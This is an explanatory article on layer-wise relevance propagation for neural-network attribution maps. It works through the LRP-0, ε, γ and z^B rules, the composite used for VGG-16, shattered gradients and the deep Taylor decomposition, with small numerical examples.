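# Layer-wise relevance propagation: the rules in Montavon and colleagues' 2019 overview

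## What relevance propagation computes

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining why a neural network gave a particular output for a particular input. It passes the output score backward through the network, layer by layer, splitting each neuron's share among the neurons that feed into it, until every input has a share. The share of a neuron or input is called its relevance, written $R$. The relevances of the inputs together form an attribution map, which for an image is usually a heatmap.

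In *Tutorial*, a walk-through of the method with code, Montavon (2016) fed a photograph of a castle to VGG-16, a convolutional network that sorts images into 1,000 classes. The network's score for "castle" was 11.029, ahead of "church" at 9.522 and "monastery" at 9.401. "Street sign" and "traffic light", which are also in the picture, both scored a little over 7. These scores don't show which of the image's roughly 50,000 pixels produced the 11.029. Montavon therefore propagated the castle score back to the pixels with a combination of propagation rules. In the resulting image, red marks evidence for the class and blue marks evidence against it. The outline of the castle came out red, while a traffic sign and a roof on the left came out blue.

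### The attribution problem

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, the paper that introduced LRP, posed the problem as one of decomposition. Given a classifier $f$ and an image $x$, find a number $R_d$ for each pixel $d$ such that

$$f(x) \approx \sum_d R_d,$$

where a positive $R_d$ marks evidence for the class and a negative one marks evidence against it.

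Relevance propagation differs from sensitivity analysis, which measures how strongly the score responds to changes in each pixel. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a linear classifier $f(x) = \sum_p x_p w_p$. The natural decomposition of its score is $R_p = x_p w_p$, while sensitivity analysis returns $w_p^2$ or $|w_p|$ and ignores the pixel's value. In the paper's example of a photograph of a scooter, the empty street gets high sensitivity because painting motorbike-like shapes there would raise the score, even though the street did nothing to produce the current score.

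Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the same distinction with money. In their example, investments of $x_1$ and $x_2$ produce capital of $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$ after ten years. The coefficients show that the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor put 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 of the final 115,000. LRP is meant to measure contributions to the total like this one, rather than the coefficients.

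In a linear model, each feature's contribution to the score is its term in the sum. A deep network has no such terms, so Bach and colleagues worked one layer at a time. They defined LRP by a set of constraints, mainly that the total relevance must stay the same from each layer to the next, and acknowledged that many different formulas could satisfy them. They also showed that keeping the total fixed is not enough on its own. Dividing a linear classifier's score among its features in proportion to the absolute size of each term keeps the total fixed, but it gives every share the same sign as the score, so no feature can count against the prediction.

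The 2015 paper covered neural networks and an older family of image classifiers. Grégoire Montavon, Alexander Binder, Sebastian Lapuschkin (credited in 2015 as Sebastian Bach), Wojciech Samek and Klaus-Robert Müller, who all co-wrote that paper, published the chapter *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) in a book on explainable AI. According to its abstract, the chapter discusses how to implement propagation rules efficiently, how to justify the procedure as a "deep Taylor decomposition", how to choose a rule for each layer, and how to extend LRP to models other than deep networks. It starts from a 2015 rule, which it calls LRP-0.

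### The basic rule

The rules are easiest to state for a ReLU network, in which each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Let $a_j$ be the activation of neuron $j$ in one layer and $w_{jk}$ the weight from $j$ to neuron $k$ in the layer above. Then

$$a_k = \max\Big(0, \sum_{0,j} a_j w_{jk}\Big).$$

The zero under the summation sign stands for the bias, the constant that each neuron adds to its sum. The bias counts as the contribution of an extra neuron whose activation $a_0$ is always 1 and whose weight is $w_{0k}$.

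Propagation begins at the top. The output neuron for the class in question gets a relevance equal to its own score, and every other output neuron gets zero. Let $z_k = \sum_{0,i} a_i w_{ik}$ be the sum that neuron $k$ forms before its ReLU, with $i$ running over all the neurons that feed it, the bias neuron included. LRP-0 then computes the relevance of each neuron $j$ from the relevances $R_k$ in the layer above:

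$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\, R_k.$$

The numerator is what neuron $j$ contributed to neuron $k$ during the forward pass, and the denominator is the total of all contributions to $k$. Neuron $j$ therefore receives the same fraction of $k$'s relevance as it contributed of $k$'s input, and its own relevance is the sum of what it receives from every neuron it feeds.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs with activations 1 and 2, weights 3 and −1, no bias, and a relevance of 1 to distribute. The inputs contribute $1 \times 3 = 3$ and $2 \times (-1) = -2$, for a total of 1. The first input therefore receives $3/1 \times 1 = 3$ and the second $-2/1 \times 1 = -2$. These shares add up to the original relevance of 1, but each is larger than 1 in magnitude. This happens whenever positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, and the fractions grow without limit as their denominator, the total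 contribution, approaches zero. Bach and colleagues noted this drawback of the rule in the 2015 paper.

### Conservation and the bias

Conservation is the property that the shares add up to the original relevance. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare it to Kirchhoff's law for electrical circuits, under which the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out. If conservation holds at every neuron, it holds for every layer, and the pixel relevances sum to the output score.

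A bias disturbs this. Give the neuron above a bias of 1. The total in the denominator becomes $3 - 2 + 1 = 2$, and a relevance of 1 now splits into 1.5 for the first input, −1 for the second and 0.5 for the bias. The two real inputs together hold only 0.5. The other half has gone to the bias neuron, which has nothing below it to pass relevance on to. In general, writing $b_k$ for the bias,

$$\sum_j R_{j \leftarrow k} = R_k\Big(1 - \frac{b_k}{z_k}\Big),$$

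where $R_{j \leftarrow k}$ is the share that passes from $k$ to $j$ and the sum leaves out the bias neuron. A negative bias works the other way. With a bias of −0.5 the denominator is 0.5, the inputs receive 6 and −4, and the relevance below has doubled to 2. Exact conservation among the real inputs thus belongs to networks without biases. Bach and colleagues suggest redistributing the bias's portion over the inputs where an exact sum matters.

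### Why LRP-0 alone adds nothing to the gradient

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and no biases. The first hidden neuron computes $3x_1 - x_2$ and the second computes $-x_1 + 2x_2$. If their activations are $a_1$ and $a_2$, the output is $2a_1 + a_2$. When $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, the hidden activations are 1 and 3, and the output is 5.

LRP-0 assigns the hidden neurons relevances of 2 and 3. The first passes 6 to $x_1$ and −4 to $x_2$, and the second passes −1 to $x_1$ and 4 to $x_2$. So $x_1$ ends with a relevance of 5 and $x_2$ with 0.

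The derivative of the output with respect to $x_1$ is $2 \times 3 + 1 \times (-1) = 5$, and with respect to $x_2$ it is $2 \times (-1) + 1 \times 2 = 0$. Multiplying each derivative by its input again gives 5 and 0. This method, called gradient × input, is simpler than LRP's rules and needs only the ordinary backpropagation that every deep-learning library provides.

The agreement is general, and the proof goes by induction from the top layer down. Let $g_k$ be the derivative of the output score with respect to $a_k$. At the output neuron the relevance is the score itself and the derivative is 1, so $R_k = a_k g_k$ holds there. Suppose it holds throughout some layer. If neuron $k$ is active, its activation equals its weighted sum, so the denominator in LRP-0 is just $a_k$, and it cancels against the $a_k$ in $R_k = a_k g_k$. If $k$ is inactive, its activation is zero, so its relevance is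 zero and it passes nothing down. What remains is

$$R_j = a_j \sum_{k\ \text{active}} w_{jk}\, g_k = a_j g_j.$$

The last step uses the chain rule and the fact that the derivative of a ReLU is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. The relation therefore holds one layer lower, and the same argument repeats at each layer down to the pixels.

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues gave an early version of this argument in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), and Kindermans, Müller and colleagues gave the short induction in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016). Both arguments require the bias to be in the denominator, as in the formula above. Both extend to max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest activation in each small region, provided that all the relevance goes to the neuron with that activation. Shrikumar and colleagues also note that, because the denominators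 cancel, gradient × input gives the exact LRP-0 result without dividing by small numbers. This avoids the instability that Bach and colleagues worried about when every layer uses LRP-0.

This depends on using ReLU. Ancona and colleagues show that for a general activation function $f$, the rule is equivalent to backpropagation with the derivative of $f$ replaced by the ratio $f(z)/z$. For ReLU, the ratio equals the derivative. The sigmoid is one half at zero, so its ratio becomes very large near zero, and in their experiments the attributions were concentrated on a few features and became largely uninformative.

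LRP-0's arithmetic is correct. For any one image, a ReLU network behaves as a linear function with the inactive neurons switched off, and Kindermans and colleagues observe that LRP-0 decomposes exactly that function. But the linear function may be quite different for the next image, even when the two images look the same.

### Shattered gradients

Even the small network above behaves this way. When $x_2$ rises from 2 to 2.9, the output stays at 5 and the relevances stay at 5 and 0. At 3.1, the first hidden neuron is off. The output rises only to 5.2, but the relevances jump to −1 and 6.2, so the first input, which had all the relevance, now counts as evidence against the output.

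A deep network has many such switches. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) measured their effect in ReLU networks with one input, one output and 200 neurons per hidden layer, recording the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With a single hidden layer the gradient changed gradually from one input to the next, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, with no visible relation between neighbouring points. They prove that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs falls as $1/2^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers, so it is below one thousandth at ten layers. This happens because, in their model, each input activates half the neurons in a layer, but any two inputs share only a quarter. Only one in $2^L$ of the paths through the network that are open for one input is therefore also open for the other.

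This theorem applies to untrained networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to lessen during training. They also find it much milder in residual networks, which have connections that skip layers. With suitable normalisation, the correlation in these networks falls only as $1/\sqrt{L}$. So the theorem alone does not show that a trained image classifier has noisy gradients.

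There is more direct evidence for that. In *Toward Interpretable Machine Learning*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) ran the trained VGG-16 on consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, and the gradient of the "barbell" score changed far faster than the score did. Montavon and colleagues slid a handwritten "2" across a trained network's field of view and tracked the relevance in each quarter of the image. The score varied fairly little, while the gradient × input relevances changed abruptly. These are single demonstrations by LRP's developers, but Ancona and colleagues, who have no stake in the method, saw something similar on Inception V3, a large image classifier. Every gradient-based method they tried, including LRP, poorly predicted whether a feature's effect was positive or negative, and the heatmaps were full of fine-grained noise.

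Multiplying by the input can make a map look cleaner than it is. Kindermans and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and found the LRP-0 maps very crisp, partly because the black background has the value zero, so it must receive zero relevance. When they added random noise to the images, the maps deteriorated, although the plain gradient stayed fairly stable. The noise entered the maps through the input factor, a separate weakness from shattering.

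Researchers still disagree about where the noise in gradient maps comes from. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists three hypotheses: that the noise faithfully describes what the network does, that it comes from meaningless local jumps in a piecewise linear function, and that important features have small gradients because the score has saturated. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) attributes much of the noise to max-pooling, after an experiment in which switching to average pooling clearly changed the gradient's high-frequency content. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats it as uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model. If the noise is faithful, an LRP rule that smooths it away makes the heatmap easier to read but also discards information about the network.

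The 2019 chapter addresses this problem by not using LRP-0 in every layer. Its other rules enlarge the denominator of the fraction in the formula or give extra weight to positive contributions, so $a_k$ no longer cancels and the result is no longer the gradient times the input.

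## The ε, γ and z^B rules and where each is used in a network

To propagate relevance through a layer, a program needs the layer's activations, its weights and the relevances that arrive from the layer above. Which rule produced those relevances doesn't matter, so each layer can have its own rule, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) points out. A composite assigns different rules to different layers. Montavon's tutorial follows the 2019 chapter's composite for image classifiers, with LRP-0 in the layers nearest the output, LRP-ε in the middle, LRP-γ in the lower layers and the $z^B$ rule at the pixels.

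### LRP-0 in the top layers

Gradient shattering builds up over many layers, so LRP-0 does little harm when it is used only in the last few. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues reserve it for simple functions, such as the one the very top layers compute.

The 2019 chapter adds that concepts in the top layers are likely to be entangled. VGG-16 has 1,000 classes and 4,096 neurons in each of the two layers below its output, or about four neurons per class. A single neuron must contribute to several classes, so its activation alone doesn't show whether it supports "castle" or "church". The weight from that neuron to the castle output does show this, and LRP-0 uses that weight unchanged, including its sign. A rule that reduced the influence of negative weights would blur the difference between the two classes in the layers where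 the network separates them.

### LRP-ε in the middle layers

LRP-ε adds a small positive number to the denominator of LRP-0:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\varepsilon + \sum_{0,j} a_j w_{jk}}\, R_k.$$

An active ReLU neuron has a positive sum, so adding $\varepsilon$ makes the denominator larger and the shares smaller in magnitude. The earlier neuron has activations 1 and 2, weights 3 and −1, and a relevance of 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, its denominator is 1.25, and the shares are $3/1.25 = 2.4$ and $-2/1.25 = -1.6$. They add up to 0.8, so the rule has absorbed 0.2 of the relevance.

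How much relevance ε absorbs depends on the sum of the neuron's inputs, $z_k$. Without a bias, the fraction passed on is $z_k/(z_k + \varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a neuron whose inputs sum to 10 passes on 98% of its relevance, while one whose inputs sum to 0.1 passes on only 29%. A sum can be small because the contributions are weak or because they cancel, and cancellation makes LRP-0's fractions grow very large. Samek, Arras and colleagues describe the result as sparsification: relevance that arrives at neurons with weak net contributions largely disappears, and the strongest factors remain. Within each neuron, ε scales every input's share by the same factor, so shares of 3 and −2 become 2.4 and −1.6, which have the same ratio.

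According to the chapter, the middle layers represent concepts more separately than the top ones, but they suffer from "spurious variations". These are fluctuations in relevance that come from stacking many convolutions (layers that apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image) and don't correspond to anything important in the picture. LRP-ε is used to filter them out, but it doesn't conserve relevance, so the pixel relevances no longer sum to the output. If each layer kept 80% of the relevance, for example, eight layers would leave 17% of the score.

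### LRP-γ in the lower layers

LRP-γ enlarges the positive weights and then divides relevance as LRP-0 does. With $w^+$ for $\max(0, w)$, the enlarged weight is $v_{jk} = w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+$, and the rule is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j v_{jk}}{\sum_{0,i} a_i v_{ik}}\, R_k.$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ doubles the positive weights. The contributions in the example become 6 and −2, which total 4, so the shares are 1.5 and −0.5. The shares still add up to 1 because the same change appears in the numerator and the denominator.

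The chapter attributes the rule's stability to a limit on how large the positive and negative shares can grow, and this limit is easy to work out. Let $P$ be the sum of a neuron's positive contributions and $N$ the size of its negative ones. If the neuron is active, $P$ is larger than $N$. The negative shares together come to

$$\frac{N}{(1+\gamma)P - N}$$

times the neuron's relevance, which is always less than $1/\gamma$. At $\gamma = 1$, the negative shares therefore never exceed the relevance itself and the positive ones never exceed twice the relevance. At $\gamma = 0.25$ the limits are four and five times. LRP-0 has no limit.

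The two-input network from the previous section shows how this affects sudden jumps. Its first hidden neuron computes $3x_1 - x_2$, so with $x_1 = 1$ it switches off when $x_2$ reaches 3. The table compares LRP-0 in both layers with a composite that uses LRP-0 in the upper layer and LRP-γ ($\gamma = 1$) in the lower one.

| $x_2$ | Output | LRP-0: $x_1$, $x_2$ | With LRP-γ: $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
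| 2 | 5 | 5, 0 | 2.57, 2.43 |
| 2.9 | 5 | 5, 0 | −0.07, 5.07 |
| 3.1 | 5.2 | −1, 6.2 | −0.46, 5.66 |

At $x_2 = 2.9$ the first hidden neuron is nearly off and has a relevance of only 0.2. LRP-0 splits this into 6 for $x_1$ and −5.8 for $x_2$, and both amounts drop to zero when the neuron switches off. LRP-γ splits it into 0.39 and −0.19, so the input relevances change much less when the neuron switches off.

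In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues describe this as a smoothed version of the chain rule. In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU multiplies the signal by 1 or 0. Under LRP-γ, the multiplier is the neuron's actual sum divided by its enlarged sum. This ratio shrinks gradually to zero as the neuron approaches the point of switching off. In the example, it is 0.25 at $x_2 = 2$ and about 0.03 at $x_2 = 2.9$. Samek and colleagues also describe the result as a gradient biased towards positive values.

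The chapter uses LRP-γ in the lower layers because it spreads relevance over a whole feature, such as the edge of a tower, instead of scoring each pixel separately. Neighbouring pixels on an edge often have opposite effects on a neuron, so LRP-0 produces speckles of red and blue. Samek, Arras and colleagues argue that each pixel's individual effect is often hard to identify, so it is more practical to assign relevance to a group of pixels together. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) states that relevances in the lower layers need to be smoother because these layers are close to the map that people will look at. That reason is about making the map easier to read, so it would apply even if the speckles accurately described the network.

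### The z^+ rule and the older αβ rule

As γ grows, the shares in the one-neuron example approach 1 and 0. At $\gamma = 10$ they are already 1.06 and −0.06. The limit is the $z^+$ rule, which counts positive contributions only. If $z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$ is what neuron $j$ contributes to neuron $k$, and $z_{jk}^+$ equals that contribution when it is positive and zero otherwise, the rule is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_{0,i} z_{ik}^+}\, R_k.$$

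The 2015 paper had already separated positive from negative contributions with the αβ rule:

$$R_j = \sum_k \left(\alpha\, \frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_{0,i} z_{ik}^+} - \beta\, \frac{z_{jk}^-}{\sum_{0,i} z_{ik}^-}\right) R_k,$$

where $z_{jk}^-$ equals the contribution when it is negative and zero otherwise. Conservation requires $\alpha = \beta + 1$. Montavon and colleagues read the first term as relevance for the inputs that excite the neuron and the second as "counter-relevance" for those that inhibit it. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 gives the $z^+$ rule. They report that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, an early image classifier, while α = 1 and β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

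In the one-neuron example, LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 gives shares of 2 and −1. The shares stay the same if the second contribution shrinks from −2 to −0.1, because β fixes the total of the negative shares regardless of how large the negative contributions are. For the smaller contribution, LRP-γ with $\gamma = 1$ would give shares of 1.02 and −0.02. It still favors positive contributions, but it gives a small negative contribution a small share.

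An advantage of the fixed totals is that they limit how strongly the αβ rule can amplify relevance across a whole network. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2026) derives an upper bound on this amplification that doesn't depend on the size of the weights, whereas the corresponding bound for the gradient grows with them. The paper compares the effect to gradient clipping, which caps gradients during training.

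### The z^B rule at the pixels

LRP-γ and the αβ rule assume that a layer's inputs are zero or positive, like the outputs of ReLU neurons, but pixel values can be negative. In the digit images of Montavon's tutorial, black is −1 and white is +1, so zero is middle grey. LRP-0 would give every middle-grey pixel zero relevance simply because of how brightness is encoded.

The $z^B$ rule uses the lowest and highest values that a pixel can take, $l_i$ and $h_i$. With $w^-$ for $\min(0, w)$, it divides the relevance of each neuron $j$ among the pixels in proportion to a quantity $q_{ij}$:

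$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{m} q_{mj}}\, R_j, \qquad q_{ij} = (x_i - l_i)\, w_{ij}^+ + (x_i - h_i)\, w_{ij}^-.$$

The numerator $q_{ij}$ is the pixel's contribution minus the lowest it could have made. If the weight is positive, the lowest contribution comes from the darkest value, $l_i$, and the numerator is $(x_i - l_i)w_{ij}$. If the weight is negative, it comes from the brightest value, $h_i$, and the numerator is $(h_i - x_i)|w_{ij}|$.

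Suppose a neuron with relevance 1 has two input pixels, both bounded by 0 and 1. The first has value 0.5 and weight 2, and the second is black, with value 0 and weight −1. The first pixel's numerator is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$. The second contributes 0 but would contribute −1 if it were white, so its numerator is $0 - (-1) = 1$. The $z^B$ rule therefore gives each pixel 0.5, whereas LRP-0 would give all the relevance to the first.

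The black pixel counts as evidence because the neuron responds to the pixel being dark. In Montavon's digit maps, for example, two bars of empty background next to a "3" are red, since ink there would probably turn the digit into an "8". A patch of background above a "4" likewise supports "4" over "9".

The numerators are never negative, so every pixel's share has the same sign as the relevance it comes from. Any evidence against a class must therefore arise in the layers above. The denominator leaves out the bias, so this last step passes on all the relevance that reaches it. For inputs without known bounds, the chapter lists the $w^2$ rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the input values.

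### One formula and four steps

LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ are special cases of one generic rule:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\, \rho(w_{jk})}{\varepsilon + \sum_{0,j} a_j\, \rho(w_{jk})}\, R_k,$$

where $\rho$ is a function that transforms the weights and the bias. For LRP-0 and LRP-ε it leaves them alone, and for LRP-γ it is $\rho(w) = w + \gamma w^+$. Montavon's code computes the rule in four steps:

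1. A forward pass through the layer with transformed weights: $z_k = \varepsilon + \sum_{0,j} a_j\, \rho(w_{jk})$.
2. A division: $s_k = R_k / z_k$.
3. A backward pass: $c_j = \sum_k \rho(w_{jk})\, s_k$.
4. A product: $R_j = a_j c_j$.

For the one-neuron example with $\gamma = 1$, these steps give $z = 4$, then $s = 0.25$, then $c = 1.5$ and $-0.25$, and finally shares of 1.5 and −0.5.

Only the third step, the sum that gives $c_j$, would be awkward to program by hand. In a convolutional layer, the same weights connect thousands of pairs of neurons, and the sum has to run over the right pairs. Automatic differentiation, which deep-learning libraries use to compute derivatives for training, already keeps track of these pairs. Since $z_k$ is a linear function of the activations, its derivative with respect to $a_j$ is $\rho(w_{jk})$. Therefore $c_j$ is the derivative of $\sum_k z_k s_k$ with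 respect to $a_j$, provided that the program treats $s_k$ as a constant. The programmer copies the layer with transformed weights, runs it forward, divides, uses the library to compute the derivative, and multiplies.

The $z^B$ rule fits the same scheme but uses three forward passes instead of one. These send the pixels through the original weights, the lower bounds through the positive weights, and the upper bounds through the negative weights. Samek and colleagues computed 204 explanations per second for VGG-16 on a graphics processor, and reported that the whole procedure takes about three times as long as a single forward pass.

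### The castle composite

Montavon and colleagues assigned the rules as follows for the castle photograph. The layer numbers start at zero and count ReLU and pooling operations as separate layers, so they go well past 16.

| Layers | Rule | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| 31 and above (the dense layers) | LRP-0 | none |
| 17 to 30 | LRP-ε | ε = 0.25 × the root mean square of the layer's sums $z_k$ |
| 1 to 16 | LRP-γ | γ = 0.25 |
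| 0 (the layer that reads the pixels) | $z^B$ | bounds for black and white |

Scaling ε with the root mean square of a layer's sums, which measures their typical size, makes its effect comparable across layers. A neuron whose sum equals the root mean square keeps 80% of its relevance, as in the one-neuron example. A fixed ε could absorb almost all the relevance in a layer with small activations and almost none in a layer with large ones.

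VGG-16 also contains max-pooling layers, which the chapter suggests treating as average pooling when propagating relevance backward. Average pooling is a linear layer with equal positive weights, so the ordinary rules apply to it. If a pooling region holds activations of 4, 2, 1 and 1, LRP-0 gives them half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth of the relevance. Samek, Arras and colleagues mention the alternative of giving all the relevance to the 4. Substituting average pooling affects only the explanation, since the network has already computed its scores with max-pooling.

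Montavon and colleagues plotted the relevance at layers 31, 21, 11 and 1 as it was propagated back towards the input. At each layer, they summed it over all the feature maps (grids of neurons that each respond to one kind of pattern). The plots become steadily sharper towards the input. The last step sums the relevance over the three colour channels to give the final map, which shows the castle's outline in red.

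The traffic sign and roof are blue in that map, which means that both lowered the castle score, according to LRP. The network has separate classes for street signs and thatched roofs, both among its ten highest scores for this photograph, and training pushes the scores of competing classes apart. That may be why features of one class count against another, although the map alone can't confirm it. If every layer above the pixels had used the $z^+$ rule, a positive castle score could not have produced negative relevance anywhere, so the sign could not have been blue. In this composite, γ is small enough to let some negative evidence through.

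### Choosing the rules

Montavon and colleagues advise anyone applying LRP to a new task to inspect the properties of the network's layers carefully and to ask users which kind of explanation they find easiest to understand.

The first half of this advice can be followed in different ways. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) follows earlier work in using LRP-ε for the dense layers and LRP-γ for every convolutional layer except the first, so the rules change at different layers than in Montavon's version. It gives 0.25 as the common value for γ, but finds that results depend heavily on it. Other networks may need different composites. Samek, Arras and colleagues note that LRP-ε worked well on a convolutional network for text. For a model that answers questions about images, they used the $z^+$ rule in the image-processing part because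 earlier experiments had favoured it over a composite.

They also offer a default for an unfamiliar ReLU network, the $z^+$ rule in every hidden layer, which has no parameter to set. They find it somewhat unselective on ordinary image classifiers. If the task has an objective measure of explanation quality, they suggest trying many combinations and keeping the best, and they consider the number of adjustable parameters useful for this. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* describes the same parameters as the main problem with these rules, because users have to adjust them for each dataset. Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, call fitting the rules to the parts of a model "highly important" for good results, but point out that Captum, a widely used library, offers only LRP-ε and no way to assign rules by layer.

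Relying on a person to judge the heatmaps is the riskier part. Samek and colleagues acknowledge that we generally can't collect correct explanations to compare a heatmap with, because we would already need to know how the network decides. A user who tries several composites on the castle photograph and keeps the clearest map may be keeping the one that looks most like a castle, and that choice could hide any reliance on the sky.

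## The justification by deep Taylor decomposition

People choose composites by eye, which would matter less if there were an independent reason to prefer some rules to others. In the 2019 chapter, Montavon and colleagues look for one in deep Taylor decomposition, a theory that treats each step of the backward pass as a first-order Taylor expansion. The theory came after the method. The same five researchers set it out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), which appeared in a journal in 2017.

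### Expanding the whole network

A first-order Taylor expansion estimates a function's value at $x$ from its value and slope at a reference point $\tilde{x}$:

$$f(x) \approx f(\tilde{x}) + f'(\tilde{x})\,(x - \tilde{x}).$$

The function $f(x) = \max(0, 2x - 4)$ equals 6 at $x = 5$. At the reference point $x = 2$, the function is zero and its slope on the active side is 2, so the first-order expansion gives $0 + 2 \times 3 = 6$. This is exact because the function is a straight line between the two points. For the curved function $x^2 - 1$, expanding from 1 to 3 gives $0 + 2 \times 2 = 4$, but the true value is 8.

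The literature on LRP uses the name root point for $\tilde{x}$, since it is normally a point where the function is zero. The first term then vanishes and only slope times distance remains. A function of several inputs has one such product for each input, and these products can serve as relevances:

$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde{x}}\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i).$$

Montavon and colleagues apply this to ReLU networks without biases by placing the root point next to the origin, on the line from the origin to $x$. The network is linear along that line, so the expansion is exact and gives gradient × input. In the two-input network from the first section, the output near $(1, 2)$ is $5x_1$. The origin is the only root that borders this linear piece, so the relevances are again 5 and 0.

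A root point elsewhere might give a more useful answer, but it is hard to find. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, list the reasons LRP's developers gave for not expanding the whole network at once. A tiny change to an image can alter the output drastically, so the nearest root may differ from the photograph only by a faint pattern that explains nothing about the castle. Searching for a better root means solving a non-convex problem, which may fail. Shattering also makes the gradient noisy.

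Sixt and Landgraf consider the size of the network's linear regions a more general problem. A linear region is a connected set of inputs over which the gradient stays the same. In the worst case, the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so each can be tiny. If the root point lies outside the input's region, its gradient may be completely different, and the error of the expansion is then unbounded.

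### One neuron at a time

Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands the relevance of one neuron at a time, as a function of the activations in the layer below. *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, a workshop paper, points out that a single ReLU neuron is linear wherever it is active. This makes its root points easy to find.

The relevance of a neuron is more complicated than its activation, because it also depends on everything above. The theory replaces it with a simple model:

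$$R_k = c_k \max\Big(0, \sum_{0,j} a_j w_{jk}\Big),$$

where $c_k$ is a constant. At the actual input this is always true of an active neuron for some $c_k$. In Montavon's four-step procedure, $c_k$ is the number that the third step computes, and the fourth step multiplies it by the activation. The model adds the assumption that $c_k$ would keep the same value if the lower activations moved to the root point.

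With LRP-0 in every layer above, $c_k$ is the gradient of the output with respect to $a_k$, so it stays constant until some neuron above switches on or off. LRP-γ does not guarantee this. In the two-input network, LRP-γ in the lower layer gave $x_1$ a relevance of 2.57 when $x_2$ was 2, and −0.07 when $x_2$ was 2.9. Since $x_1$ was 1 in both cases, these are also its values of $c$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were neurons in the middle of a larger network, $c$ for $x_1$, which is assumed to be constant, would have changed sign without any neuron switching.

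Sixt and Landgraf note that no single $c_k$ can be right for all inputs, because a different input can produce a completely different output. They accept that it could be right locally if the root point stays in the input's linear region. Their statement of the model also requires $c_k$ to be positive. Composites that allow negative relevance, such as the one for the castle, violate this condition, although the algebra below works for either sign.

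### The root point behind each rule

When neuron $k$ is active, the slope of $R_k$ with respect to $a_j$ is $c_k w_{jk}$. Neuron $j$'s term in the expansion is therefore

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = c_k w_{jk}\,(a_j - \tilde{a}_j),$$

and each rule corresponds to a choice of $\tilde{a}$. The neuron with activations 1 and 2, weights 3 and −1, and a relevance of 1 can serve as a check. Its own activation is 1, so $c_k = 1$.

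LRP-0 uses the origin as the reference point for the Taylor expansion. Setting $\tilde{a}_j = 0$ reduces the first-order term for input $j$ to $c_k w_{jk} a_j$, which is the LRP-0 formula because $c_k = R_k / z_k$. In the example, this gives 3 and −2.

To match the formula, the bias neuron must also be zero at the origin, although its activation is otherwise always 1. If only the real inputs are zero, the receiving neuron's sum equals its bias. LRP's developers had proposed restricting biases to zero or below so that the origin would be a root point. Sixt and Landgraf object that with a bias of −1, both the output and the gradient are zero at the origin, so the expansion assigns nothing to any input.

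LRP-ε scales the activations down instead of removing them:

$$\tilde{a}_j = \frac{\varepsilon}{a_k + \varepsilon}\, a_j, \qquad a_j - \tilde{a}_j = \frac{a_k}{a_k + \varepsilon}\, a_j.$$

Since $c_k a_k = R_k$, each share becomes $a_j w_{jk} R_k / (a_k + \varepsilon)$, which is the LRP-ε rule. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the reference point is $(0.2, 0.4)$, and the shares are $3 \times 0.8 = 2.4$ and $-1 \times 1.6 = -1.6$. The neuron still outputs $3 \times 0.2 - 0.4 = 0.2$ at this point, so it isn't quite a root. That 0.2 is the term $f(\tilde{x})$ of the expansion and is the relevance that LRP-ε absorbs.

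For LRP-γ and the $z^B$ rule, one starts at the actual activations and moves along a direction $d$ until the neuron's sum reaches zero. Write $\tilde{a}_j = a_j - t d_j$. The sum falls by $t \sum_i w_{ik} d_i$, so the step must be $t = a_k / \sum_i w_{ik} d_i$. Substituting this into the expansion gives

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{w_{jk} d_j}{\sum_i w_{ik} d_i}\, R_k.$$

The constant $c_k$ has dropped out, which is why the rules never require anyone to calculate a root point.

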